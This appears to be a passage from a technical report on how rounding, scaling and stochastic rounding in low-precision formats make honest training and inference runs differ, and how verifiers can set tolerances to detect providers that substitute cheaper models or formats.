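The damage from changing a scale depends on more than the size of the change. Doubling a power-of-two scale leaves many decoded values unchanged because the old and new sets of representable values overlap. Changing an E4M3 scale by 10% moves nearly every nonzero value in its block, although some values also move to a neighbouring FP4 value, which partly offsets the shift.

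Changing a scale shared by a whole tensor affects more numbers at once. Suppose a bfloat16 tensor has about a million entries and a rounding flip changes the largest. Current scaling then changes the FP32 scale by 0.4 to 0.8%, which shifts every decoded value. About one in 16 entries, or 65,000, also rounds to a different E4M3 value. If honest accumulators differ by about a millionth, so that one bfloat16 entry in 8,192 flips, the largest entry flips in about one tensor in 8,192. These scale changes add an average of eight changed entries per tensor, about as many as ordinary flips do. However, the additional changes are concentrated in a few tensors with tens of thousands each, while nearly all tensors have only the eight or so from ordinary flips.

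A verifier that sets its tolerance from a few hundred honest tensors would probably never see such an event. The 12-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's NVFP4 paper has 124 linear layers. If each used the five FP8 tensors that Nvidia's delayed-scaling software tracks, the event would occur about once every 13 training steps.

NVFP4 has the same weakness because every block scale depends on the tensor's FP32 scale. If the tensor's largest value changes by one bfloat16 step, about one block in 16 gets a new E4M3 scale, even if the block's own values are unchanged. *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tensor scale with one for every 128 values, which would limit the effect to eight blocks. The paper also reports that, late in training, more and more scaled weights lie close to the midpoints between FP4 values. A small change in scale would therefore round more weights to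 a different FP4 value than it would if the weights were evenly spread.

Power-of-two scales also help verification because multiplying by them normally causes no rounding. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) tested this with 8-bit integers, whose products a chip can add exactly in any order. After the sum, a kernel must multiply by one scale for the activations and another for the weights. With ordinary scales, two common kernels produced identical bits in only 8 of a model's 196 linear layers. With power-of-two scales, they agreed in all 196, and the generated text matched for all eight test prompts. The change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from −0.28% to +0.48% across three model sizes. Power-of-two scales would not guarantee exact agreement in FP8, where sums can still depend on the order of addition. Even so, according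 to Nvidia's *Common API* documentation, its FP32 block scales are restricted to powers of two by default.

### Scales that depend on other requests or earlier steps

During inference, several customers' requests may share one scale. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantamination* that the serving program vLLM, when it converts a model to FP8 at run time, computes one scale for the entire batch by default. A large activation in one request then changes the rounding of the others. The verifier therefore cannot reproduce the scale from one customer's request alone, even with identical hardware and batch size.

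Computing a separate scale for each token removes this dependence. Fixing the scales before deployment also removes it, as *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) shows for text classifiers that use 8-bit integers. Fixed scales also prevent two honest runs from landing on opposite sides of a boundary between scales.

Delayed scaling instead bases the scale on past steps. By default, Nvidia's software keeps the largest magnitude from each of the last 1,024 steps, sets the scale from the greatest of them and clips any current value that exceeds the resulting range. If two runs record different values for one of these magnitudes, their scales differ only if it is the largest in the history. They then differ until a larger magnitude arrives or this one leaves the history, up to 1,024 steps later. An alternative setting uses only the most recent magnitude, so the same discrepancy would affect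 the scale only at the next step.

A verifier who replays training from a saved copy therefore needs the history as well as the weights. Without it, the replay's history starts at zero and its first scales will be wrong. Nvidia's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* explains that the software stores this history as extra parameters and, by default, combines the maxima from all GPUs in a group. If the trainer turns off that combining, each GPU has its own history, and all of these histories must be saved for a restart to be numerically identical.

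### Loss scaling

Training in FP16 uses another scale factor, which affects every gradient in the model. The gradients are calculated by working backwards through the layers from the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* documentation explains that many gradients are too small for FP16 and become zero, so the corresponding weight updates are lost. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward calculation, which makes all the gradients larger by the same factor. The software then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights.

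The machine-learning library PyTorch starts with a loss-scaling factor of 65,536, or 2¹⁶. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. If no value becomes too small or too large for the format, every later sum rounds at the same significant bit, and dividing by the factor restores the result the run would have produced without scaling. A fixed factor therefore barely changes the relative discrepancy between two honest runs, except in the smallest gradients, which without scaling would be zero in both runs or fall where FP16's relative precision is poor.

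Adjusting the factor during training causes the trouble. By default, if any gradient becomes infinite or invalid, PyTorch skips the weight update and halves the factor. After 2,000 consecutive steps without such a gradient, it doubles the factor. These repeated increases make occasional overflows a normal part of training.

FP16 rounds numbers of 65,520 or more to infinity. Suppose the largest scaled gradient is 65,510 in one honest run and 65,530 in the other, a difference of 0.03%. The first run updates its weights, while the second overflows, skips the update and halves its loss-scaling factor. Their weights now differ by a whole update. The difference in factors does little harm in itself because both are powers of two, but the first run, with its larger factor, may soon overflow on a batch that the second handles normally. The two runs would then have skipped different batches and so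 learned from different data.

How often this happens depends on how much the runs already differ. If overflowing gradients are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the first doubling above the limit, a relative difference of 0.1% would split the runs at about one overflow in 700, and a difference of 1% at about one in 70. Even one such split in a long training run would invalidate an end-to-end tolerance based on runs that skipped the same steps.

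Training in bfloat16 usually avoids the problem. The format has nearly the range of FP32 and can hold far smaller gradients than FP16, so trainers rarely need loss scaling or the rule that skips updates. FP8 and FP4 training still needs scales, but these apply to individual tensors or blocks, and changing one does not cancel an update.

### Recording decisions and checking them

The verifier can remove most of this discrepancy if the trainer records its scales and skipped steps. But copying the record without checking it would let a dishonest trainer make its values coarser with needlessly large scales, or report false overflows to avoid training on some of the agreed data. The verifier should instead compute its own maximum and accept a different recorded scale only where honest numerical discrepancy could explain the difference. Srivastava and colleagues' auditor treats individual rounding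 choices in a similar way.

Suppose honest computations of a block's maximum differ by at most 0.3%. Under the basic rule, a verifier that finds a maximum of 7.99 in an MXFP4 block could accept a recorded scale of either 1 or 2. It can then copy the trainer's scale and compare the rest of the block with a tight tolerance. If the verifier finds a maximum of 7.5, it should reject a recorded scale of 2. If the rule instead chooses the scale that minimizes squared error, the verifier must check whether the two candidate scales gave nearly equal errors, because the block's maximum alone does not determine the scale.

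FP32 scales have no isolated boundaries to check. The verifier can instead check that the recorded scale differs from its own by no more than the expected honest difference, and then use the recorded scale. This prevents a single flip in the largest value from changing tens of thousands of other entries. The verifier should copy the trainer's decision on whether to skip a step only if its own largest scaled gradient is close to 65,520. Otherwise, it should require the trainer to skip the step if that gradient is above the limit and to take the step if it is below.

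A scale shared by a whole inference batch is harder to verify. The customer's request sets a minimum, because the batch's largest value cannot be smaller than the request's. But a provider could claim almost any larger scale and attribute it to another customer's request. Agreeing on per-token or fixed scales prevents this.

The settings of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of the storage the records would need. It trained on 10 trillion tokens at about 6 million per step, or roughly 1.7 million steps. For FP8, the estimates below count one scale per tensor per step. For NVFP4, they count only the activations in the 28 feed-forward blocks, as if all of these used the format.

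| Record | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Skipped steps, one bit each | 0.2 MB for the whole run |
| FP8 scales for five tensors in each of 124 layers | 2.5 KB per step, or 4 GB for the run |
| NVFP4 activation scales in all feed-forward blocks | 270 GB per step |
| The same scales for one 8,192-token sequence in one block | 13 MB |

Skipped steps and tensor scales take little enough storage to record throughout training, but NVFP4 block scales take too much. MXFP4 would halve that storage because each scale covers twice as many values. The trainer could also record only the scales whose maxima lie close to a boundary. But if the values are already in bfloat16, a margin of one bfloat16 step on either side still includes one block in 64 for power-of-two scales and one in eight for E4M3.

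It would be more practical for the verifier to request block scales only for the operations it samples. The trainer could recompute them on its original equipment, since Cankaya's repeated inference runs matched exactly when the set-up stayed fixed. The trainer would gain little by altering the scales, because the verifier accepts a different scale only near a boundary.

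## How far honest inference runs differ in each format, and the tolerances that result

A verifier that compares finished answers will find large differences between honest runs in bfloat16 and almost none in FP32. But FP32 inference is slow, and providers normally serve models in 16 bits or fewer. Practical methods therefore compare something other than finished text, and the tolerance each needs depends on the format and on which set-ups the verifier accepts as honest.

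### Finished answers

Yuan and colleagues gave maths and programming tests to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model answered every question under 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The models always picked the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic all 12 of a model's answers to a question would have been identical.

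The table gives the results for AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. The length columns show how much the length of answers to the same question varied, in tokens, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Length, bfloat16 | Length, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
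| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 9,190 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9,349 | 7,822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 119 | 50 |

In FP32, all these figures were zero, but some differences remained on the other tests. On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the first model's answers varied in length by 139 tokens in FP32, compared with 2,774 in bfloat16.

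FP16 helped the reasoning models less than expected from its finer steps, and it made the accuracy of one of them less steady, although 30 questions is a small sample. The probable reason is that the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and a single changed token can change the rest of an answer. FP16 makes a change less likely at each token, but a long answer has thousands of tokens where one could occur. The other two models had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and for them FP16 cut the variation in answer length by more than half.

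To get FP32's consistency with less memory, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for the calculations. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB instead of 28 GB, but the chip still does its arithmetic in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* measured 38% more latency on an Nvidia A10G when the whole model computed in FP32. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found FP32 inference nearly three times slower than 16-bit inference. Both results suggest how much LayerCast's arithmetic might slow inference, although neither test used LayerCast. The slowdown would affect every request, including the many that nobody checks.

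### Near ties between tokens

Two parties can also use different 16-bit formats without intending to, because serving software may convert the same published model to bfloat16 on one machine and FP16 on another, depending on its default settings. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* tested this on six models. Repeated runs in the same format matched to the last bit, but 49 to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and the test.

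The texts diverged where two tokens were almost equally likely. TinyLlama's answers diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. At the points of divergence, the leading token's logit was typically about 0.00001 above the runner-up's, and in 30 cases the two were equal in bfloat16. At comparable points in the answers that agreed, the typical lead was 5.9. Exact ties are common in bfloat16 because logits between 16 and 32, for example, can only be multiples of 0.125.

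Checking answers for correctness instead of comparing text does not reliably solve the problem. On a programming test, only 26% of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs matched token for token across the two formats, but 98% of the programs had the same pass or fail result. But on maths problems, changing the format made a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, for 19% of prompts.

The paper's best remedy recomputes only the model's final multiplication in FP32, and only when the two highest logits are within 0.001 of each other. That happened at about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to latency. On the A10G, it raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models that benefited most. Also using FP32 in earlier layers reduced agreement, from 63% to 44% in one test. The remedy stopped working at batch sizes of 8 or more. When the whole model ran in FP8, it raised agreement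 by only one percentage point, because most of the difference then came from the earlier layers.

Naming the format in the agreement removes this source of disagreement without any extra computation. To handle differences between GPUs or batch sizes, the verifier can feed the provider's tokens through the model and check each one. A near tie then affects only one comparison, because both sides continue from the same text.

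### Token probabilities from two programs

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning already make this kind of comparison. Fast inference software generates the answers, and separate training software then calculates the probability of every token in them. Both programs use the same weights, so any difference in their results is numerical. The inference software works token by token, much like a provider, while the training software processes a whole answer at once, like a verifier.

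Qi and colleagues measured the disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which wrote 32 answers to each question from two maths competitions. They compared the probability that each program gave to a complete answer. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16, although FP16's steps are only eight times finer. The ratio may be larger because of how small differences add up over an answer. The spread of the log-probability difference grows in proportion to the error at each token, but the average difference grows with the square of that error. An eightfold reduction in the error could therefore shrink the mismatch by a factor of 8 to 64, depending on the measure used.

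FP16 ran as fast as bfloat16 in these experiments. Parties who agree on FP16 could therefore use a tighter tolerance without losing speed, provided the model's values fit within the format's narrower range. Gemma-3-4B's values exceeded that range and overflowed in Khatri's runs.

Even at the start of training, the two programs' probabilities for a few tokens could differ by 0.9 in one training framework and by almost 1 in another. A tolerance on the largest difference would have to accept nearly anything, so a verifier needs to average over many tokens or compare values that are less sensitive to rounding.

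### Tolerances on the hidden state

The largest entries of the hidden state are less sensitive in this way, which is why *TOPLOC* compares only the top 128. Ong and colleagues set separate limits for bfloat16 and FP32, based on the largest differences between honest runs:

| | bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest honest mean difference, in steps | 6.3 | 180 |
| Limit on the mean difference, in steps | 10 | 256 |
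| The same limit for values between 1 and 2 | 0.078 | 0.00003 |
| Largest honest number of mismatched exponents | 28 | 1 |
| Limit on mismatched exponents | 38 | 8 |

The FP32 limit is 2,560 times tighter than the bfloat16 limit, but FP32 steps are 65,536 times finer, so the FP32 limit allows more steps. In bfloat16, the final rounding of each sum often removes small differences. In FP32, the sums and the results have the same precision, so an error of several steps in a long sum remains in the result.

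The difference in tolerance determines which substitutions the verifier can catch. When the agreed format was FP32 and the provider used bfloat16, the mean difference was at least 27,892 FP32 steps, more than 100 times the limit. Such a provider would fail even if all its earlier calculations were perfect, because rounding the final values to bfloat16 moves them by a quarter of a bfloat16 step on average, or 16,384 FP32 steps. When the agreed format was bfloat16 and the provider used FP32, the provider passed easily.

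FP8 is much harder to detect when the agreed format is bfloat16. In preliminary tests, Ong and colleagues could tell the two apart only by a small margin. They think a reliable test might need both sides to use the same devices and the same method of computing attention. It might also need a separate limit for each answer, because some answers are numerically less stable than others.

Matching the GPU alone would reduce the discrepancy only slightly. The largest mean difference was 5.1 steps when generation and checking both ran on an A100, and 6.3 steps across different GPUs. Much of the discrepancy therefore probably comes from the verifier's shortcut of processing the whole text in one pass instead of token by token.

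That shortcut makes the check practical. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used *TOPLOC* in a real reinforcement-learning run, in which untrusted computers generated the training text. The verifier could check an output up to 100 times faster than the computer had produced it. It could also check only a random sample of outputs, since the computers did not know which ones it would choose.

Some problems with *TOPLOC* are unrelated to how tight its limits are. A provider could write the text with a small model, then run the agreed model over it once to get valid hidden states. A customer could also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding differences and make an honest provider fail the check.

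### Checking tokens with a shared seed

*DiFR* addresses the cheap-model trick by checking how the provider chose each token. Serving software commonly adds random noise to every logit, in proportion to the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and verifier share a random seed, they add the same noise, so only a difference in the logits can change the choice. The verifier runs the provider's text through the model, adds the noise and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. This shortfall is zero if they chose the same token and small if they disagreed over a near tie. The verifier caps extreme values, then averages the shortfall over many tokens.

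Karvonen and colleagues tested this with 2,000 prompts and three models. They compared bfloat16 inference with vLLM on one H200 GPU, the reference, with honest runs on other equipment and with several kinds of cheating. One kind of cheating was storing the key-value cache in FP8. This cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not recompute them. The table shows the 99th percentile of the shortfall, which only one token in 100 exceeds, for two of the models.

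| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B: matching tokens | Llama: shortfall | Qwen3-30B-A3B: matching tokens | Qwen: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as verifier | 99% | 0 | almost 100% | 0 |
| Honest, model split over four H200s | 99% | 0 | 98% | 0.10 |
| Honest, one A100 | 99% | 0 | 97% | 0.61 |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 0 | 95% | 2.26 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 97% | 0.24 | 96% | 0.52 |
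| FP8 model | 97% | 0.24 | 97% | 0.41 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 1.04 | 93% | 1.35 |

For Llama, every honest set-up was closer to the reference than any of the cheats. The third model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. With both of these models, the test needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an FP8 cache, because even a cheating provider usually picks the same token as an honest one.

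Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder to check. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so a tiny numerical difference can switch a token to a different sub-network. *DiFR* measures detection by the chance that a batch of tokens from a cheating run scores worse than a batch from an honest one. For 4-bit weights, this chance passed 99.9% with batches of 300 tokens. For an FP8 cache, it was 97.9% with 1,000 tokens, 99.8% with 3,000 and essentially 100% with 10,000.

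A second version of the test needs far fewer tokens but requires the provider to send extra data. Both sides compress the hidden state with the same random projection, and the verifier measures the distance between the results. The test detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens and an FP8 cache from 16. Detecting the FP8 cache with a score of 0.999 required 0.28 bytes of extra data per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes, 26 times as much, when the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s.

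The choice of statistic also affects how easily a provider can cheat. A simpler test, cross-entropy, measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the verifier's copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by lowering the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights from 1.0 to 0.89, which made its text as predictable on average as honest text. The shared-seed test still caught the substitution because lowering the temperature changes which tokens are sampled with a given seed.

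### Who decides what counts as honest

The Hugging Face run of Qwen3-30B-A3B was honest by the agreement's terms, since it used the right weights, format and sampling settings. Yet its tokens matched the reference less often than those generated with an FP8 cache or even with 4-bit weights. A tolerance wide enough to accept this run would also accept cheats that save the provider money, but under a narrower one the verifier could accuse a provider that runs the correct model with ordinary software.

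Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their main comparison for this model. They considered differences as large as those from an FP8 cache too big to treat as noise, but said that the choice ultimately belongs to the user. Using the size of the difference as the rule partly decides the result in advance, because excluding honest set-ups that look like an FP8 cache makes an FP8 cache easier to detect. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. The A100 run stayed in the comparison, although its shortfall in the table is slightly larger than that of the FP8 cache.

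They also suggest a simpler way to set the tolerance, by running one reference system with a small deliberate change, such as an FP8 cache, and accepting anything that differs no more than that. The verifier then doesn't have to test every possible set-up, but this also allows every provider to use an FP8 cache or make any other change with an equally small effect.

It would be fairer to name the acceptable software and hardware in the agreement, before any measurement. The provider could then declare which permitted set-up it used, and the verifier could compare the provider's results with a reference run on the same set-up. With matched set-ups, *DiFR* can detect a small temperature change that a range pooled across set-ups would hide. A provider would gain little from falsely declaring a noisy set-up, because its results would have to match the reference for that set-up, not just fall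 within a wide shared range.

Audit results can depend heavily on the specification, including the prompt template. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They note that the check works without the provider's cooperation at temperature zero, because sampling adds no random noise. Groq's results fell between the bfloat16 reference and the one with an FP8 cache, which fits its advertised set-up. Three services differed more than expected, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt template, which probably caused much of the difference, rather than the arithmetic. Such an audit can find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could evade it by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

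### Single operations in FP32

*TAO* avoids much of this difficulty by checking one operation at a time in FP32. Yao and colleagues tested its measured tolerances on an image classifier, an image generator and two language models, and found no false alarms. They also simulated a dishonest provider that altered intermediate values to change the model's output while staying within the limits. This attack never succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when they were made three times looser. Against the theoretical worst-case limits alone, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B.

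The checking software added only 0.3% to the running time of FP32 inference with Qwen3-8B. A provider that normally uses bfloat16 would first have to switch to FP32, which adds much more overhead.

The method also assumes that every chip uses round-to-nearest and resolves exact ties in the standard way, so its theoretical limits allow for an error of only half a step per rounding. Stochastic rounding can move a number by almost a whole step, so an honest provider that used it could exceed those limits.

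### When FP8 or FP4 is the agreed format

*TOPLOC* and *DiFR* treat FP8 as a departure from the agreed format, and *TAO* tests only FP32. None of them calibrates a tolerance for a provider that has openly agreed to use FP8 or FP4. The closest case is Silicon Flow, which advertised FP8 and was one of the five services in the *DiFR* audit. Karvonen and colleagues compared its output with a bfloat16 reference and found about the same average difference as in their own FP8 run. That supports the provider's claim, but another change with an effect of that size would have given the same result. Running the reference in FP8 would be a stronger test, because any rounding errors common to both runs would cancel out.

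It is uncertain how wide the tolerance would then need to be. In Khatri's measurements, two bfloat16 runs with different batch sizes were 1.1 to 1.3 times as far from each other as either was from an FP32 run. If FP8 behaves similarly, two honest FP8 runs on different equipment would differ slightly more than an FP8 run differs from a bfloat16 one. About 3% of tokens mismatch when a bfloat16 verifier checks an FP8 provider, so perhaps 3 to 4% would mismatch between two honest FP8 parties. The verifier would have to accept the same amount of disagreement that now reveals when a provider has substituted FP8 for bfloat16. It could probably still detect 4-bit weights, which caused mismatches at 7 to 8% of tokens.

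This estimate is probably too high, because both parties would load the same FP8 weights. Rounding can differ only in the activations, which each party rounds as it runs the model.

For the same reason, 4-bit weights do not necessarily require a wide tolerance. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the *DiFR* tests keeps its activations in 16 bits. If both parties agreed to use that version, their honest discrepancy should be close to that of an ordinary bfloat16 model. A model that also rounds its activations to FP4 could need a far wider tolerance. Parties that agree to use "4-bit inference" should therefore specify whether only the stored weights are in 4 bits or the activations are too.

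## What stochastic rounding does to two honest runs

If two runs draw different random numbers for stochastic rounding, they round about a third of their values differently, even when the values were identical before rounding. Round-to-nearest would give identical results in that case. If the runs use the same random numbers, they disagree as rarely as under round-to-nearest.

### The rule and an example

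Suppose x lies between two neighbouring values of a format, a and a + s. Stochastic rounding rounds x up to a + s with probability q = (x − a)/s, and down to a with probability 1 − q. A value the format can hold exactly stays as it is. The average result is a(1 − q) + (a + s)q = a + sq, which equals x, so the rounding has no bias. For example, with a step of 1, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

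El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, illustrate the benefit by rounding π to four digits again and again and adding up the results. Round-to-nearest always gives 3.142, which is 0.00041 too high, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of terms. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 about 41% of the time. Most of the errors then cancel, and the total error grows only with the square root of the number of terms. With 10,000 terms and an otherwise exact sum, the results are:

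| Rounding | Typical error of the sum | Typical difference between two honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 4.07 | 0 |
| Stochastic, different random numbers | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic, same random numbers | 0.05 | 0 |

Stochastic rounding makes the sum about 80 times more accurate, but it also makes two honest runs differ where they would otherwise agree, unless they use the same random numbers.

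### Why trainers accept the noise

Training changes each weight by many tiny amounts, and a coarse format can lose them all. In bfloat16, for example, a weight of 1 stays at 1 under round-to-nearest however many increases smaller than 0.0039 it receives. This is called stagnation. Stochastic rounding instead occasionally moves the weight by a whole step of 0.0078. If each update is 0.0001, the weight moves about once in 78 updates, and after 1,000 updates it has risen by 0.1 on average, which is the correct total. The actual rise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so two runs with different random numbers would typically finish about 0.04 apart.

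Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, used stochastic rounding to keep a model's weights in bfloat16 without the usual FP32 copy. Their largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 10.05. The standard mixture of bfloat16 and FP32 reached 10.11 and used more memory, while pure bfloat16 with round-to-nearest reached a worse 11.64.

Large training runs keep copies of the model on several devices. Ozkara and colleagues found that these copies must share the random numbers used to round their weight updates. Otherwise the same update rounds differently on each device and the copies drift apart, as two honest runs with different random numbers would. This drift made the final model worse at a small learning rate and could make training diverge at a large one, so trainers already have a reason to control the random numbers.

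Gradients in narrow formats have a similar problem, because round-to-nearest turns every entry smaller than half a step into zero. Wang, Duan and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026), using a 12-layer language model trained with 8-bit integers on Google's TPU chips. The final loss was 5.106 with gradients rounded to nearest and 4.929 with gradients rounded stochastically, compared with 4.892 for training in bfloat16.

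Stochastic rounding makes the error in individual values larger. Averaged over all positions within a step, its mean square error is s²/6, twice that of round-to-nearest. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains why it is still worth using for gradients. The gradient of a weight averages over many tokens, which reduces random errors, but a bias in one direction does not average out and can compound across layers and training steps. In the forward pass, where the model computes its output, the size of the error matters more than its bias.

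### Which values to round at random

A linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient for the layer below, and by the activations to get the gradient of the weights. Each multiplication has two inputs, so a 4-bit recipe must specify a rounding method for six inputs.

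Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, tried stochastic rounding in each place separately while training a 350-million-parameter model in NVFP4. It lowered the training loss in three places and raised it in the other three. Nvidia's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* differs in only one place:

| Multiplication | Input | Chmiel and colleagues | Nvidia |
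|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | weights | nearest | nearest |
| Forward | activations | nearest | nearest |
| Gradient for the layer below | incoming gradient | stochastic | stochastic |
| Gradient for the layer below | weights | nearest | nearest |
| Gradient of the weights | incoming gradient | stochastic | stochastic |
| Gradient of the weights | activations | stochastic | nearest |

In Nvidia's tests, whether training was stable depended on which values were stochastically rounded. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably on 1 trillion tokens with stochastic rounding of the gradients, but diverged with stochastic rounding of the weights or the activations. Using it for every input in the backward pass was little better than using it for the gradients alone. A 12-billion-parameter model converged properly only with stochastic rounding of the gradients in both backward multiplications.

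Nvidia's recipe has another source of randomness. Before rounding the inputs for the gradient of the weights, it applies a random Hadamard transform, which flips some signs at random and then mixes each group of 16 values so that no single extreme value dominates. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) uses the same transform to limit the noise of stochastic rounding, and estimates that with both techniques the backward pass can run more than 1.3 times as fast as in FP8. Nvidia chooses the random signs once and uses them in every layer throughout training, so a verifier needs to know only 16 signs. Without them, the verifier would round different numbers from the trainer's.

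Developers now use stochastic rounding in very large training runs. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes switching from simulating NVFP4 with bfloat16 multiplications to using the chip's own 4-bit multiplication. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable training on up to 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the recipe to a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia believes this is the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training so far. To estimate how much NVFP4 reduced quality, it switched to bfloat16 at three points in the run and continued for 74 billion tokens each time. The average difference in training loss was below 0.4%.

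In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab described a slightly different recipe for its model Inkling 2 Small. The forward pass uses NVFP4 in most of the large layers, while the backward pass uses MXFP8 with stochastic rounding. The model has 594 billion parameters, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, which repeats the developer's model card.

A verifier should allow for precision changing partway through a run. Chmiel and colleagues calculate that 4-bit training stops being effective once the typical gradient falls below about √3 times the rounding noise, and they finish training with a bfloat16 backward pass. Nvidia recovered most of its lost quality by raising the precision of the forward pass for the last 18% of training, and did not see that gain from changing the backward pass. Stochastic rounding would therefore stop near the end of training under Chmiel and colleagues'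 recipe but continue under Nvidia's, so the agreement needs to state when any switch takes place.

Stochastic rounding also occurs in inference. The compressed version of Nemotron 3 Ultra has layers that carry a running summary of the text from token to token, and Nvidia stores this summary in FP16 with stochastic rounding. Each rounding adds little noise because FP16's steps are small, but the summary can carry that noise to later tokens.

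### One rounding with different or identical draws

Suppose two honest runs reach exactly the same value x and then round it using independent random numbers. If each rounds up with probability q, their results differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is zero when the format can hold x exactly, one half when x is midway between two neighbours, and 1/3 on average over all positions within a step. Every disagreement is a whole step s, so the mean square difference is s²/3. More accurate arithmetic before the rounding cannot reduce it, because the two runs already have the same x.

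The rate can be lower for real gradients, many of which are much smaller than a step. If a value is one twentieth of the way from 0 to the next representable number, two runs would disagree on it only 9.5% of the time. *Nemotron 3 Super* found about three times as many zeros among the weight gradients in NVFP4 as in bfloat16, because very small values had rounded to zero. After a Hadamard transform, the values roughly follow a bell curve that covers several steps, so one in three is a good estimate of the disagreement rate.

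Wang and colleagues describe stochastic rounding with a random threshold R between 0 and 1, where a value rounds up if q is at least R. Two runs that share their draws use the same R, so they always agree if they also have the same x. If one run has x and the other has x + d, with d smaller than s, they disagree only when R falls between their two positions within the step. This has probability d/s, the same as under round-to-nearest.

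The d/s rule is more reliable here. Stochastic rounding is equivalent to adding a random offset of up to half a step in either direction and then rounding to nearest. When two runs share the draw, they add the same offset, which in effect shifts the midpoints between neighbouring values by a random amount. The rule therefore holds for every individual value, even in FP4, whereas under round-to-nearest it holds only on average.

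For bfloat16 values between 2 and 4, the step is 1/64. If the runs' accumulators differ by 2⁻²⁰, then d/s is 2⁻¹⁴:

| | Independent draws | Same draws |
|---|---|---|
| Values that differ | 1 in 3 | 1 in 16,384 |
| Mean square difference | 0.33 s² | 0.00006 s² |
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.58 s | 0.008 s |

In a tensor with a million values, about 333,000 would differ with independent draws and about 61 with the same draws.

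A verifier with independent draws can still detect some cheating by averaging over many values. Suppose a cheat shifts every value by a tenth of a step, up or down at random. This raises the mean square difference by 0.01 s², or 3%, and the verifier would need about 20,000 values to distinguish the increase from chance. If the two runs shared their draws, the shift would make one value in ten differ, and a few dozen values would usually reveal it. Averaging does not help if the cheat changes only a few values, because with independent draws a whole-step difference in any one of them looks normal.

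### Many roundings in a row

Sharing the draws helps much less when the verifier compares only the final result of a long computation. Under round-to-nearest, tiny differences in a deep network grow until each rounding adds about s²/6 to the mean square difference, and the same happens with shared stochastic draws. If two runs' values differ by a number of steps with fractional part f, rounding both with the same draw adds f(1 − f)s² to the squared difference on average. For a tiny difference d, this increase is almost exactly s·d. Once the differences spread over several steps, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average increase is s²/6.

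Independent draws add s²/3 to the variance of the difference between the two runs, starting with the first rounding. Wang and colleagues derive the same quantities for a method that saves computing time by using one threshold for many entries of a tensor. Each entry's error has a variance of about s²/6, and the errors of two entries with the same threshold have a covariance of about s²/12. The difference between those two errors therefore has a variance of about 2(s²/6 − s²/12), or s²/6.

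The next table applies these rules to the simple deep-network model used earlier for round-to-nearest, starting from d/s = 2⁻¹⁴. The middle columns give the mean square difference accumulated so far.

| Number of roundings | Independent draws | Same draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 s² | 0.00006 s² | 5,500 |
| 2 | 0.67 s² | 0.006 s² | 107 |
| 3 | 1.0 s² | 0.06 s² | 16 |
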